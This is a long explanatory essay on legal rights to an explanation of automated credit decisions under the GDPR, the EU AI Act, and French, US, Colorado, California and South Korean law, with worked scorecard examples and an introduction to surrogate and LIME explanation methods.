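The CJEU began with the wording of Article 15, which is equally binding in every official language. The Dutch term for "meaningful" suggests usefulness, the Romanian term relevance and the Spanish term importance. The English and German terms can also mean that the information is easy to understand. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be both relevant and easy to understand. For "logic", the Czech version uses a word for procedure and the Polish version a word for principles, and the judges combined the two.

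They then concluded that, for automated decisions, the main purpose of the information is to let people give their point of view and contest the result, as Article 22 allows, and that nobody can do this properly without understanding the reasons. From this and Recital 71 they derived "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result in the person's own case. This refutes the argument that Article 15 covers only a general description. Selbst and Powles had offered much the same reasoning eight years earlier.

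The controller must explain, concisely and in plain language, the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. According to the Court, neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. In the terms used here, the Court asks for something like a structural explanation, and a computational trace does not meet the requirement.

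The person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used. A complicated calculation does not excuse the controller from explaining this. The lender with the ensemble must therefore explain as much as the lender with the scorecard, though it will find the explanation much harder to write.

For profiling like CK's, the judges suggested a shorter form of explanation. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This counterfactual explanation contains less information than a structural one. If the lender tells the applicant that it would have approved her if she had not missed a payment, she learns one way to pass the threshold but not how the other features combine. The judges said only that the national court "could" accept this, which implies that another court could ask for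 more.

The Court neither adopted the expert's list nor forbade disclosing the formula, so a controller may attach the formula to a readable explanation. The objection is also to complex formulas, and the scorecard's rule is one line of school arithmetic. It would be strange if a lender broke the law by sending it with a few words of explanation.

The judges held that if the Vienna court finds that the agency told CK about one score but a different one was behind the refusal, the agency must explain the difference. She is also entitled to see the profile that the phone company received.

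### When the company says its method is secret

Under EU law, a trade secret is information that is not generally known in the trade, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. Austrian case law treats the algorithm behind a credit profile as a trade secret. Austria's data protection act also generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a business secret.

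The CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow a general exclusion of this kind. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much she may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the 25 profiles on the expert's list. Secrecy may shorten an explanation, but the company can't use it to refuse all information.

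The Vienna court had pointed out that if only the judges see the formula, CK still can't check it or build an argument on it. She has to rely on the judges, or an expert they appoint, to notice what she might have noticed herself. However, the company does have to show the formula to the judges, which makes bluffing harder.

PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that in May 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court rejected a credit agency's trade secrets claim and gave the agency four weeks to explain its procedure. The agency had not specified which information was secret, and had not submitted it despite the court's repeated requests.

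### Two letters to the applicant

Suppose the applicant with 310 points asks the lender to explain its decision, and the lender replies:

> Our automated system assessed your application using recognised statistical methods. It considered your income, your debts, your payment record and your address, and gave each an appropriate weight. Your score did not meet our requirements.

This letter would very probably fail, although it is short, easy to read and names the kinds of data the lender used. She can't tell from it which items counted against her, how close she came to approval, or what income the lender believes she has. The lender could send the same letter to everyone it refuses. Two weeks after the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, warned the country's credit agencies that a general description of the scoring method would probably not suffice,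 that the answer must relate to the individual case, and that it could fine companies that fall short.

A better letter might read:

> We refused your loan application because it scored 310 points and we require 330. A computer calculated the score from four facts, and no member of staff took part. Every applicant starts with 300 points. Your income of 2,400 euros a month added 120, and your two years at your address added 20. Your debt payments of 900 euros a month took off 90, and your one missed payment took off 40. We would have approved the loan if you had not missed a payment, or if your debt payments had been 700 euros a month. If any of these facts is wrong, or if you disagree with the decision, you can write to us and a member of staff will review it.

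She can now see that the missed payment decided the outcome, and she can object if it isn't hers. The letter effectively includes the formula, but readers don't need algebra to follow it.

The letter would probably pass, but it doesn't explain why time at an address should count at all, which is what the consumer in Hesse wanted to know about her SCHUFA score. "Principles" could include the reason for using a feature, or only how the lender uses it. The judgment doesn't settle this, and a court that cares about her ability to contest the decision might well want the reason too.

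A letter about the ensemble is harder to write. The lender can still list her four facts and give the threshold. It can't give a fixed number of points for each fact, but it could say that debt payments and missed payments generally lower the score, and name a change that would have led to approval. Whether that is enough depends partly on how accurate these statements must be.

### How accurate must the explanation be, and who checks it?

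The explanation has to describe what the controller "actually applied", so a false one breaks the law even if it is easy to read. But the Court did not say how much error a short explanation may contain. Suppose the ensemble does have the dip in scores for incomes between 2,350 and 2,450 euros, and the lender tells the applicant that a higher income raises the score. She has a good argument that the explanation is wrong, because Article 15 is about her own result.

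A counterfactual is easier to get right in this respect, because the lender can test it by changing the debt payments in her file and running the model again. If the result is an approval, the counterfactual is true of the model, even if nobody understands why.

The applicant can't run that test herself. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be detailed enough for her to verify that it matches the real decision. The CJEU answered this question together with the others and included no such requirement. It noted only that she can check her personal data through her general right of access. She can therefore find out whether the missed payment is hers, but she has to rely on the lender's statement that it lowered her score by 40 points.

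This is the weakest part of the ruling. CK had already received information that seemed to contradict the facts, and her remedy is another explanation from the same agency. Most people would not have understood the expert's list, but it would have let someone on her side check the calculations. An explanation people can understand doesn't meet the need for a record an expert can verify, and the Court required the controller to give her only the explanation.

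Authorities and courts can do the checking instead. The GDPR lets a data protection authority demand all the information it needs from a controller, so the authority could have a file rescored and compare the result with the letter. But such a check may come late. In the Austrian case of May 2025, the agency had answered the original request in November 2018 and denied making automated decisions at all. According to PPC Land, the fact that the agency had sent companies scores for this person in 2016 and 2018, both meaning "very good creditworthiness", came out only during the court proceedings.

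### Decisions that involve a person

If a loan officer reads an applicant's score and then refuses her, the decision may not rest "solely" on automated processing, so Article 22 may not apply. A lender could try to avoid the article by having an employee click "confirm" after every refusal. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) notes that many of the risks are the same whether a decision is fully or partly automated. Employees may lack the time, context or skill to question a computer's recommendation, and some follow it to reduce their own responsibility.

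Under the SCHUFA ruling, whether Article 22 applies depends on how strongly the lender relies on the score. If a loan officer always follows the score, the decision probably still falls under Article 22. The position is less clear if she sometimes departs from it, because the Court hasn't said how often she must do so before the decision counts as human. If she does make up her own mind, the applicant may have no right under the GDPR to an explanation of the score, even if it weighed heavily. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these decisions.

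Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has limited the right in another way. In that case, a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019. Such companies use scores to decide whether customers may pay by instalments or on invoice, and they can refuse automatically. The man later asked the credit agency to explain its scoring. A lower court ruled in his favour, reasoning that such scores are decisive for what happens to customers.

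In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling. It held that a possible effect isn't enough, and that the lower court should have established whether a specific automated decision was made about this man and how it affected him. This requirement follows from the wording of the CJEU's judgment, which covers only automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. It also makes sense if the explanation exists to help people contest decisions.

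But people often don't know whether a score influenced a refusal, a problem that vzbv has raised in Germany. Someone who suspects she was refused a contract because of a bad score may need information from the retailer to show that there was a decision before she can require the agency to explain it. A person who wants to understand her score before she applies for a loan can't rely on this right, at least in Austria.

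### The proposed amendment

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws, including the GDPR. It would replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed under certain conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

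The Commission's proposal would also settle an argument about the exception for contracts, which lets a lender automate a decision if this is "necessary" for the contract. Automation could count as necessary even if a human could also take the decision. Under the current text, one can argue that it is never necessary, since a loan officer could decide instead.

The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, accepted only part of this. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text from early in the year that appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. The recital on Article 22 in the Council's later draft negotiating mandate (June 2026) again refers to a right not to be subject to such decisions, but it keeps the Commission's point about contracts.

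That change would make it easier for the lender to defend a fully automated refusal. It wouldn't by itself remove the applicant's right to have the refusal explained, and it might give more people that right, because lenders could automate more decisions.

Changes to the right of access could matter more to her, since she uses Article 15 to ask for the explanation. The June draft would treat a request as excessive if the person is abusing the right, for example by offering to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. The controller could then refuse the request or charge a fee. That seems reasonable, but a company could also accuse people of abuse when they want the information for a dispute. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. According to a European Trade Union Institute study described in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki,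 2026), the package weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. National leaders had wanted the package finished by the end of the year, but Parliament doesn't expect to settle its position until February 2027. The final negotiations can begin only after that. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that any line of the text can still change. As of early December 2026, Articles 15 and 22 apply as the CJEU interpreted them.

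## What do the EU AI Act and laws in other countries require?

The GDPR may not entitle a refused loan applicant to an explanation if a loan officer weighed the applicant's score against the rest of the file, because the decision then didn't rest solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets rules for AI systems according to the risks they pose, could cover this refusal. It gives people a right to ask an organisation to explain a decision based on an AI system's output. Lawmakers postponed large parts of the Act in July 2026, days before Article 86 was due to apply, so it is uncertain how many people can use the right yet.

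Other laws vary widely in how much detail they require. A French public body has to tell a person how it weighted each factor in her case, while an American lender can give a reason as brief as "length of residence".

### Who can ask, and about which systems

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a right to explanation to "any affected person", according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, which reproduces the text as it has stood since 27 July 2026. The GDPR applies only if an organisation processes personal data, but Article 86 has no such condition. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an analysis from a Dutch research programme, gives the example of decisions based on anonymised location data. Such decisions can seriously affect people even though the data no longer identify anyone.

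The person sends her request to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system under its authority. A lender that bought its ensemble from a software company therefore has to answer the applicant itself. It is less clear who has to answer if the lender only buys a finished score from a credit agency, because the agency runs the system but doesn't decide about the loan, and the lender may not be "using" the agency's system. The Court of Justice closed a similar gap in the GDPR with its SCHUFA ruling, but that ruling doesn't interpret the AI Act.

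Article 86 covers only high-risk systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, apart from critical infrastructure. The remaining areas are biometrics, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The list includes credit scoring of individuals but excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

According to the Act's recitals, a system that only carries out rules written by people isn't an AI system. If the lender's staff had chosen the points on the scorecard, the Act wouldn't apply and the applicant would have no right under Article 86, though she might still have one under the GDPR. The lender would find it harder to claim this exclusion if software had derived the points from past loans.

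Article 6(3) also exempts a system in an Annex III area if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for someone else's assessment. Kowalski (2026) explains in *AI Act* that providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify. AlgoSoc worries that companies will use these exemptions to avoid explaining systems that affect people's rights. This worry is reasonable for software that sorts job applications, but less so for credit scoring, because the Act denies the exemption to any Annex III system that profiles people.

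The decision must also have legal effects for the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The GDPR has the same test, but Article 86 adds that she must "consider" the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. This makes her own view of the harm relevant, so a lender can't dismiss her request merely because it thinks refusing the loan did her no harm.

### How much the system must have contributed

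The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which the SCHUFA ruling interpreted to include scores on which another company draws strongly. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further, applying when the deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of the system. AlgoSoc reads this as covering systems that only advise as well as systems that determine the result. One of its examples is software that picks out benefit recipients for officials to investigate. Because the officials reach their own conclusions, the GDPR's rules often won't apply, even though the software determined whom they investigated.

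The article covers decisions made "on the basis of" the output, but the recitals refer more narrowly to decisions based "mainly" on it. If the loan officer treats the score as one of five things to consider, the applicant can rely on the article's wording and the lender on the recitals'. A court should prefer the article if they conflict, but it could also use the recitals to interpret "on the basis of".

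The lender can't avoid Article 86 by having an employee approve every refusal. Kowalski reports that, according to the Commission's draft guidelines, whether a system is high-risk depends only on its intended purpose, regardless of human involvement.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right (Article 86(3)). The applicant therefore uses the GDPR if the lender refused her automatically, and Article 86 if the score only helped the loan officer decide. She may not know which happened, so it makes sense to cite both laws in one letter and let the lender say which applies.

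### What the explanation has to contain

The deployer must clearly explain two things: what part the AI system played in the procedure, and what the "main elements of the decision" were. A lender that used the ensemble with a loan officer might write:

> A computer model rated your application −0.31, and we normally approve ratings of zero or more. A loan officer, who can overrule the model, read your file and agreed with the rating. The main reasons were your missed payment and your debt payments of 900 euros a month, which are high for an income of 2,400 euros.

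The first three sentences explain the system's role to her by stating what the model produced, what the lender normally does with it and who could have decided otherwise. The GDPR letter about the scorecard said less about this because no member of staff had taken part in that decision.

The last sentence gives the main elements of the decision, but the lender might argue that the Act doesn't require it, because the phrase "main elements of the decision" doesn't mention the model's logic. On a narrow reading, the main elements are that her rating was below zero and that the loan officer saw no reason to depart from it. That explanation would be true, but she would learn almost nothing from it about why she was refused. A broader reading, which would require the last sentence, fits the Act's purpose better because, according to its recitals, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising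 their rights.

BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, reads Article 86 very broadly. In its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the explanation includes the purpose of the system, the specific data it used, and how the deployer got from those data to the result. BEUC relies on the Court's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, which derived the content of a GDPR explanation from what people need to contest a decision. The same reasoning works for Article 86. But BEUC overstates its case when it adds that the two laws use the same wording, since the GDPR requires information about "the logic involved" and Article 86 doesn't mention logic.

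BEUC also wants the explanation to help people find out whether anyone has broken the AI Act, for example by training the system on biased data or failing to validate it. Article 85 lets people complain about such violations to a market surveillance authority, and BEUC argues that this right is useless to someone who doesn't know what to complain about. But how a supplier tested its model is hardly a main element of a lender's decision to refuse one applicant. An authority that can demand the supplier's documents is better placed to detect such violations. The applicant's letter needs enough detail for her to notice something odd, such as a missed payment that isn't hers.

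Article 86 sets no deadline for answering a request for an explanation. BEUC wants the Commission's guidelines to encourage deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to require them to justify any refusal within a short, fixed time. The Act's list of fines for deployers doesn't mention Article 86, so the penalty for ignoring a request depends largely on national law.

### What the loan officer must be able to understand

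The Commission's original proposal for the Act did not include a right to an explanation. According to AlgoSoc, the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most wrong decisions, and relied on existing law to deal with the rest. This is why the Act's more detailed rules on understanding a system concern the people who operate it.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover, among other things:

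- what the system is for, how accurate it is and when it is likely to fail,
- how well it performs for particular groups of people, where appropriate,
- what the deployer needs to know to interpret the output,
- any technical means the system has of helping to explain its output.

The last item applies only where relevant, so Article 13 doesn't require providers to build in SHAP or any other explanation method if deployers can interpret the output without one.

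Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a computer recommends. The loan officer therefore needs to know not only that −0.31 is below zero, but also how often applicants with this rating repay and for which kinds of applicant the model is unreliable. If the lender had few borrowers with incomes near 2,400 euros in its records, the instructions should include a warning about that.

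Neither article requires anyone to replicate the model by hand. The loan officer needs a global explanation of what the ensemble does and where it goes wrong, and the applicant needs a local explanation of her refusal. The second depends on the first, because the loan officer can't write an honest letter about the main elements of a decision if the provider hasn't explained how to interpret the score.

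### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The amendment of July 2026, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the obligations in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). For systems in the Annex III areas, these obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Articles 13 and 14 are in Section 2, so providers of these systems have until then to comply. The proposal to amend the GDPR is separate, and lawmakers are still negotiating it.

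Going by the text, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission's edition marks no amendment to the article, which is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows the Act as a whole applying from August 2026, and notes that the amendment kept this general date except for provisions with their own dates. Before the amendment, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, part of an unofficial guide to the Act, gave 2 August 2026 as the date for this article.

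However, a lender could refuse the applicant's request. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, Article 6, is in the postponed Section 1. The lender can argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 doesn't cover any before then. The applicant can reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already includes credit scoring, and that lawmakers could have said so if they wanted to postpone her right. But Annex III introduces its list as the systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2), which is part of the postponed rule.

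The lender has another argument, which could still apply after December 2027. Article 111 largely exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the amendment moved this cut-off to the new dates as well. The exemption applies to "operators", which include deployers, and covers the whole Act except its prohibitions. A lender still using a 2026 model in 2028 could therefore claim that it owes no explanation under Article 86. Lenders retrain their models on new loans, but the Act doesn't specify whether retraining the same kind of model on newer data counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

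Article 86 is therefore formally in force, but a deployer has plausible legal grounds for refusing to explain a decision. Until a court rules on those grounds, the applicant's best chance of getting an explanation is to show that the score effectively decided her case, so that she can rely on the GDPR.

### France: the weights, applied to her own case

France has required more detail than this since 2017, though only from public bodies. Under its code on relations between the public and the administration, a person who receives an individual decision based on an algorithm can ask the public body to explain it. The body must tell her how much and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision, what data it used and where they came from, what parameters it applied and, where appropriate, how it weighted them in her case, and what operations it carried out. The explanation must be intelligible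 and must not reveal secrets protected by law. The right also covers decisions in which an official took part.

If a French city used the scorecard to award interest-free loans, it would have to send the applicant her four values, the points for each, and the additions and subtractions that led to 310. She could then replicate the decision by hand. The expert in the Austrian case drew up a similar list, which also included other people's scores.

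If the city used the ensemble, these requirements would be hard to meet together. The model has 31,500 questions and no single weight for income. The city could send her all the parameters and operations, which wouldn't be intelligible, or summarise them and risk leaving out something the law entitles her to. The French list works well for formulas and tables of points, which many public bodies use to calculate taxes and benefits or to rank applicants.

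In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, upheld a law that widened the circumstances in which public bodies could let an algorithm decide alone (decision 2018-765 DC). It reasoned in part that a public body must have enough control over the algorithm and its changes to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied to them. The Council concluded that a public body may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation.

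The Council ruled out any model that keeps changing while it decides about people, because the version that refused someone in March might no longer exist when she asks about it in May. This doesn't ban machine learning, since an ensemble that the city trains once, checks and then freezes doesn't revise its own rules. The city would still have to give a detailed and intelligible explanation of the frozen ensemble's decisions, and the Council didn't say how a public body could do that with a model of this size.

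The Council also said that a public body may not let an algorithm decide alone if it can't communicate how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a company can keep using a secret method while a court or authority decides how much of it to disclose.

### Houston: scores that nobody could check

In the United States, a dispute over teachers' jobs raised the question of whether people need to be able to recompute a score. The Houston school district used EVAAS, software from the company SAS, to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS treated the method as a trade secret, so the district didn't have the full calculations and couldn't check the scores itself.

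The teachers' union sued. Under the US Constitution, a public employer that takes away a job in which someone has a protected interest must follow a fair procedure, including a real chance for the person to show that the decision is mistaken. The union's expert had limited access to the software and couldn't reproduce the scores. In May 2017 a federal court in Texas found that the teachers had no meaningful way to ensure their scores were correct, and it allowed this part of their case to go to trial. The judge noted that errors could have many causes, from typing mistakes to faults in the code. Correcting an error was also difficult because the software compared teachers with each other, so changing one score could affect the rest.

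The court rejected another of the teachers' arguments, that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for judging them. A public employer may use an imperfect measure, but it must give employees a fair way to challenge the result. The judge also didn't order SAS to reveal its method. If the union won at trial, the court could make the district stop using secret scores for dismissals and still let SAS keep its method secret.

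The case never reached trial because the district settled later in 2017, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify. The ruling is therefore a preliminary decision by one trial court, and it protects people against the government rather than private lenders.

It is also more about verification than understanding. Few teachers could have followed the statistics behind EVAAS even with full access, but an expert working for them could have recomputed the scores and found mistakes. The Austrian expert's list would have served the same purpose.

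### California: parameters, but only when no human decides

New California rules implementing the state's consumer privacy law take effect on 1 January 2027 and come closer to requiring a structural explanation. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's law, which starts to apply on the same day. A California consumer will be able to ask a business what it used an automated system for, how the system processed her information, including its parameters and its specific output, and how the business used this output to reach the decision.

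A business must also give her a notice before it uses the system. The notice must describe the categories of personal information that affect the output, the type of output, and the part a human plays, so she can learn something about the model's structure before she applies. With some exceptions, the business must let her opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

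These rights apply only if the system "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A business falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The GDPR has a similar limit but a less clear test for what the human has to do. Businesses with revenue below about $28 million also fall outside the rules, unless they handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

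### Colorado: from the principal reasons to the role of the system, and perhaps back

Colorado passed the first comprehensive AI law of any US state in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have required organisations to state the principal reasons for a harmful decision and how much the AI system contributed to it. In May 2026 the Colorado General Assembly replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the new law.

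The new law covers a broad range of decisions. A system counts if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, so the law still covers the applicant's rejection even though the loan officer was involved. But the explanation it requires is limited, and the list of what the deployer must provide doesn't mention reasons. Within 30 days of a harmful decision, the deployer must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, and tell the person how to find out the system's name and the types and sources of data it used.

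The applicant can ask for a human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, but doesn't need to see the source code or the model's weights. As under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, someone inside the organisation has to understand the system better than a rejected applicant does.

The state's attorney general must adopt rules detailing the law's requirements by 1 January 2027. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), dates from 11 August and restores the requirement to give reasons. A deployer would have to state the principal reasons specifically, not just refer to its internal standards. If a score was a principal reason, the deployer would have to disclose the score and the data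 behind it. It would also have to say if a single fact led to an automatic refusal. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant's deposit doubled because of a risk score of 82 out of 100, based on rental history and credit score. The tenant learns which factors counted, but not how they were combined or what risk score would have been low enough to avoid the increase.

Under the August draft, a deployer also breaks the law if it can't explain how the system influenced the decision or can't accurately give the principal reasons, even when the system is complex. The law firm Fisher Phillips concluded that an employer couldn't use a hiring tool in Colorado if the vendor couldn't supply the principal reasons for an individual result.

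The department published a revised draft on 6 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. Under the October draft, if a decision-maker saw the system's output and reached a consistent result, the output would be presumed to have influenced the decision unless the organisation can show otherwise. One objection is that this rule would cover a careful reviewer who agrees with the system for independent reasons. That is true, but only the organisation knows how the reviewer reached the decision. Colorado's presumption would spare people the problem faced by the man in the Austrian mail-order case, whose claim failed for now because nobody had established whether a score had led to a specific automated decision about him.

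Crenshaw also wants the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed cut-offs chosen by people. Decisions made with these cut-offs are the easiest to explain, so it would be odd to exempt them for that reason, although the EU's definition of an AI system has a similar effect. The Chamber also opposes giving people their final score, arguing that they could use it to work out a model's logic. A single score reveals very little about an ensemble, but many people could pool their scores.

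Enforcement will be lenient at first. According to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, the attorney general must give an organisation 60 days to correct a fixable violation before suing. According to Crenshaw, the department has also said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt.

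### South Korea: as far as technically possible

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, including systems that assess people for jobs or loans. Under the Act's general principles, a person affected by such a system should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind the result. The organisations responsible for the system must prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the result, the main criteria and, in outline, the data used to develop the system.

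These duties apply only as far as an explanation is technically feasible. A Korean lender that used the ensemble might therefore comply by saying that no one could reliably state the main criteria for refusing the applicant. In Colorado, under the August draft, a lender that said this would be admitting that it had broken the law. The Korean approach avoids forcing lenders to invent reasons, but it also gives people the least protection against the models they find hardest to understand.

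The Korean government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year, so organisations have had time to prepare but little pressure to test what "feasible" means. Since March 2024, South Korea's data protection law has also given people the right to ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions.

### American credit law: a few specific reasons

The oldest of these duties, and one of the least detailed, comes from the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its regulation, Regulation B. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the specific principal reasons or let her ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. According to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

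The commentary also suggests a way to choose the reasons when the lender uses a score. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and picks the factors where she scored furthest below that average. Suppose those people averaged 335 points in total on the scorecard.

| Factor | Her points | Average of applicants who just passed | Difference |
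|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | +120 | +115 | +5 |
| Monthly debt payments | −90 | −75 | −15 |
| Missed payments | −40 | −15 | −25 |
| Years at current address | +20 | +10 | +10 |

The lender would name missed payments first and debt payments second. It wouldn't have to mention the points, the threshold or the other two factors. It also wouldn't have to say in which direction a factor counted, since the commentary allows "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". The lender must name the real reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, but it doesn't have to explain the connection. This law wouldn't entitle the consumer in Hesse to an answer about her flat either.

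The ensemble has no fixed points per factor, so the lender needs another method for choosing the reasons, usually a post-hoc one. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, took the view that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau also took the view that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders against picking the nearest item from a standard checklist when it doesn't match the real reason.

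A lender's duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, and doesn't depend on either circular. A circular alone would be a weak basis for a right, because the bureau can withdraw it without changing the regulation. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. Colorado's law of May 2026 builds on this federal duty, since a lender needn't send a separate state notice if its federal notice also contains what Colorado requires.

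### The laws side by side

Quebec and the United Kingdom have rules for decisions made without human involvement. Since September 2023, an organisation in Quebec has had to tell a person, on request, which personal information it used and the reasons, principal factors and parameters that led to the decision. The UK relaxed its limits on automated decisions in a 2025 act, but organisations must still give people information about significant automated decisions and let them contest the result. People also still have the right to ask about the logic involved.

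The table starts with the laws that require the most detail about an individual decision. The order is partly a judgement, because courts have not yet ruled on what several phrases in these laws mean.

| Law | What the organisation must explain | To whom | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, public bodies | Data and sources, parameters and weights in the person's case, operations carried out | The person, on request | Yes |
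| California | Purpose, parameters, output and how the business used it | The consumer, on request | From 1 January 2027 |
| Quebec | Data used, reasons, principal factors and parameters | The person, on request | Yes |
| EU, GDPR | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The person, on request | Yes |
| UK | Information about the decision and, on request, the logic involved | The person | Yes |
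| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Main criteria and principles, as far as feasible | The affected person | Yes, but without fines at first |
| EU, AI Act, Article 86 | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision | The affected person, on request | Formally yes, but its effect is disputed |
| EU, AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | How to interpret and oversee the system | Deployers and their staff | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
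| Colorado | The decision and the system's role, plus the principal reasons under the August draft rules | The consumer, within 30 days | From 1 January 2027 |
| US, credit | Specific principal reasons, usually no more than four | The refused applicant | Yes |

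## How is a short explanation drawn from a model too large to follow?

A lender can explain its ensemble of 500 trees without reading any of the 31,500 questions inside it. It only has to run files, including invented ones, through the model and record the scores. Many post-hoc methods work this way, so the same software can explain a scorecard, an ensemble or a neural network.

The methods produce very different kinds of explanation. A *surrogate* is a small model that copies the large one. SHAP divides a score among the features. An *anchor* is a rule that nearly always leads to the same decision. A *counterfactual* is a changed file that leads to a different decision.

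The scorecard doesn't need any of them, but it is useful for trying them out because anyone can check the results by hand. The refused applicant scored 310 points on it and needed 330.

### A small model that copies the large one

To build a surrogate for the whole ensemble, a developer runs thousands of files through it and records each decision. The developer then trains a small decision tree to predict those decisions rather than who repaid, because the tree is meant to copy the ensemble, including its mistakes. To test the tree, the developer runs new files through both models and measures the share on which they agree, called the surrogate's *fidelity*.

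Suppose the resulting tree tests only whether the applicant has missed a payment and whether she earns less than 2,700 euros a month, and its fidelity is 91%. The lender could tell her, "We usually refuse people who have missed a payment and earn less than 2,700 euros a month." That is easy to understand, but it leaves out her debts, which may have mattered in her case. The 91% is also less impressive than it looks, because if the ensemble approves 80% of applicants, a tree that approves everybody would already agree with it 80% of the time.

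*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) gives such trees the highest mark for detail but the lowest for stability, because small changes in the data can produce a different tree.

A surrogate can also copy the model only in the neighbourhood of one file. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. For the applicant, it would work like this:

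1. The software makes several thousand variations of her file.
2. It runs each variation through the large model and records the score.
3. It gives more weight to the variations that are closest to her real file.
4. It fits a short weighted sum to these scores, using only a few features.

In symbols, the software looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where *f* is the large model. L measures how far the answers of *g* are from those of *f*, counting each variation according to its closeness π to her file. Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features in the sum.

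If the lender did this for the scorecard and kept the features in euros, payments and years, it would get the scorecard back. It could tell her, "For someone in your position, another 100 euros of monthly income adds five points." For the ensemble, a sentence like this would be approximate and would apply only to files close to hers.

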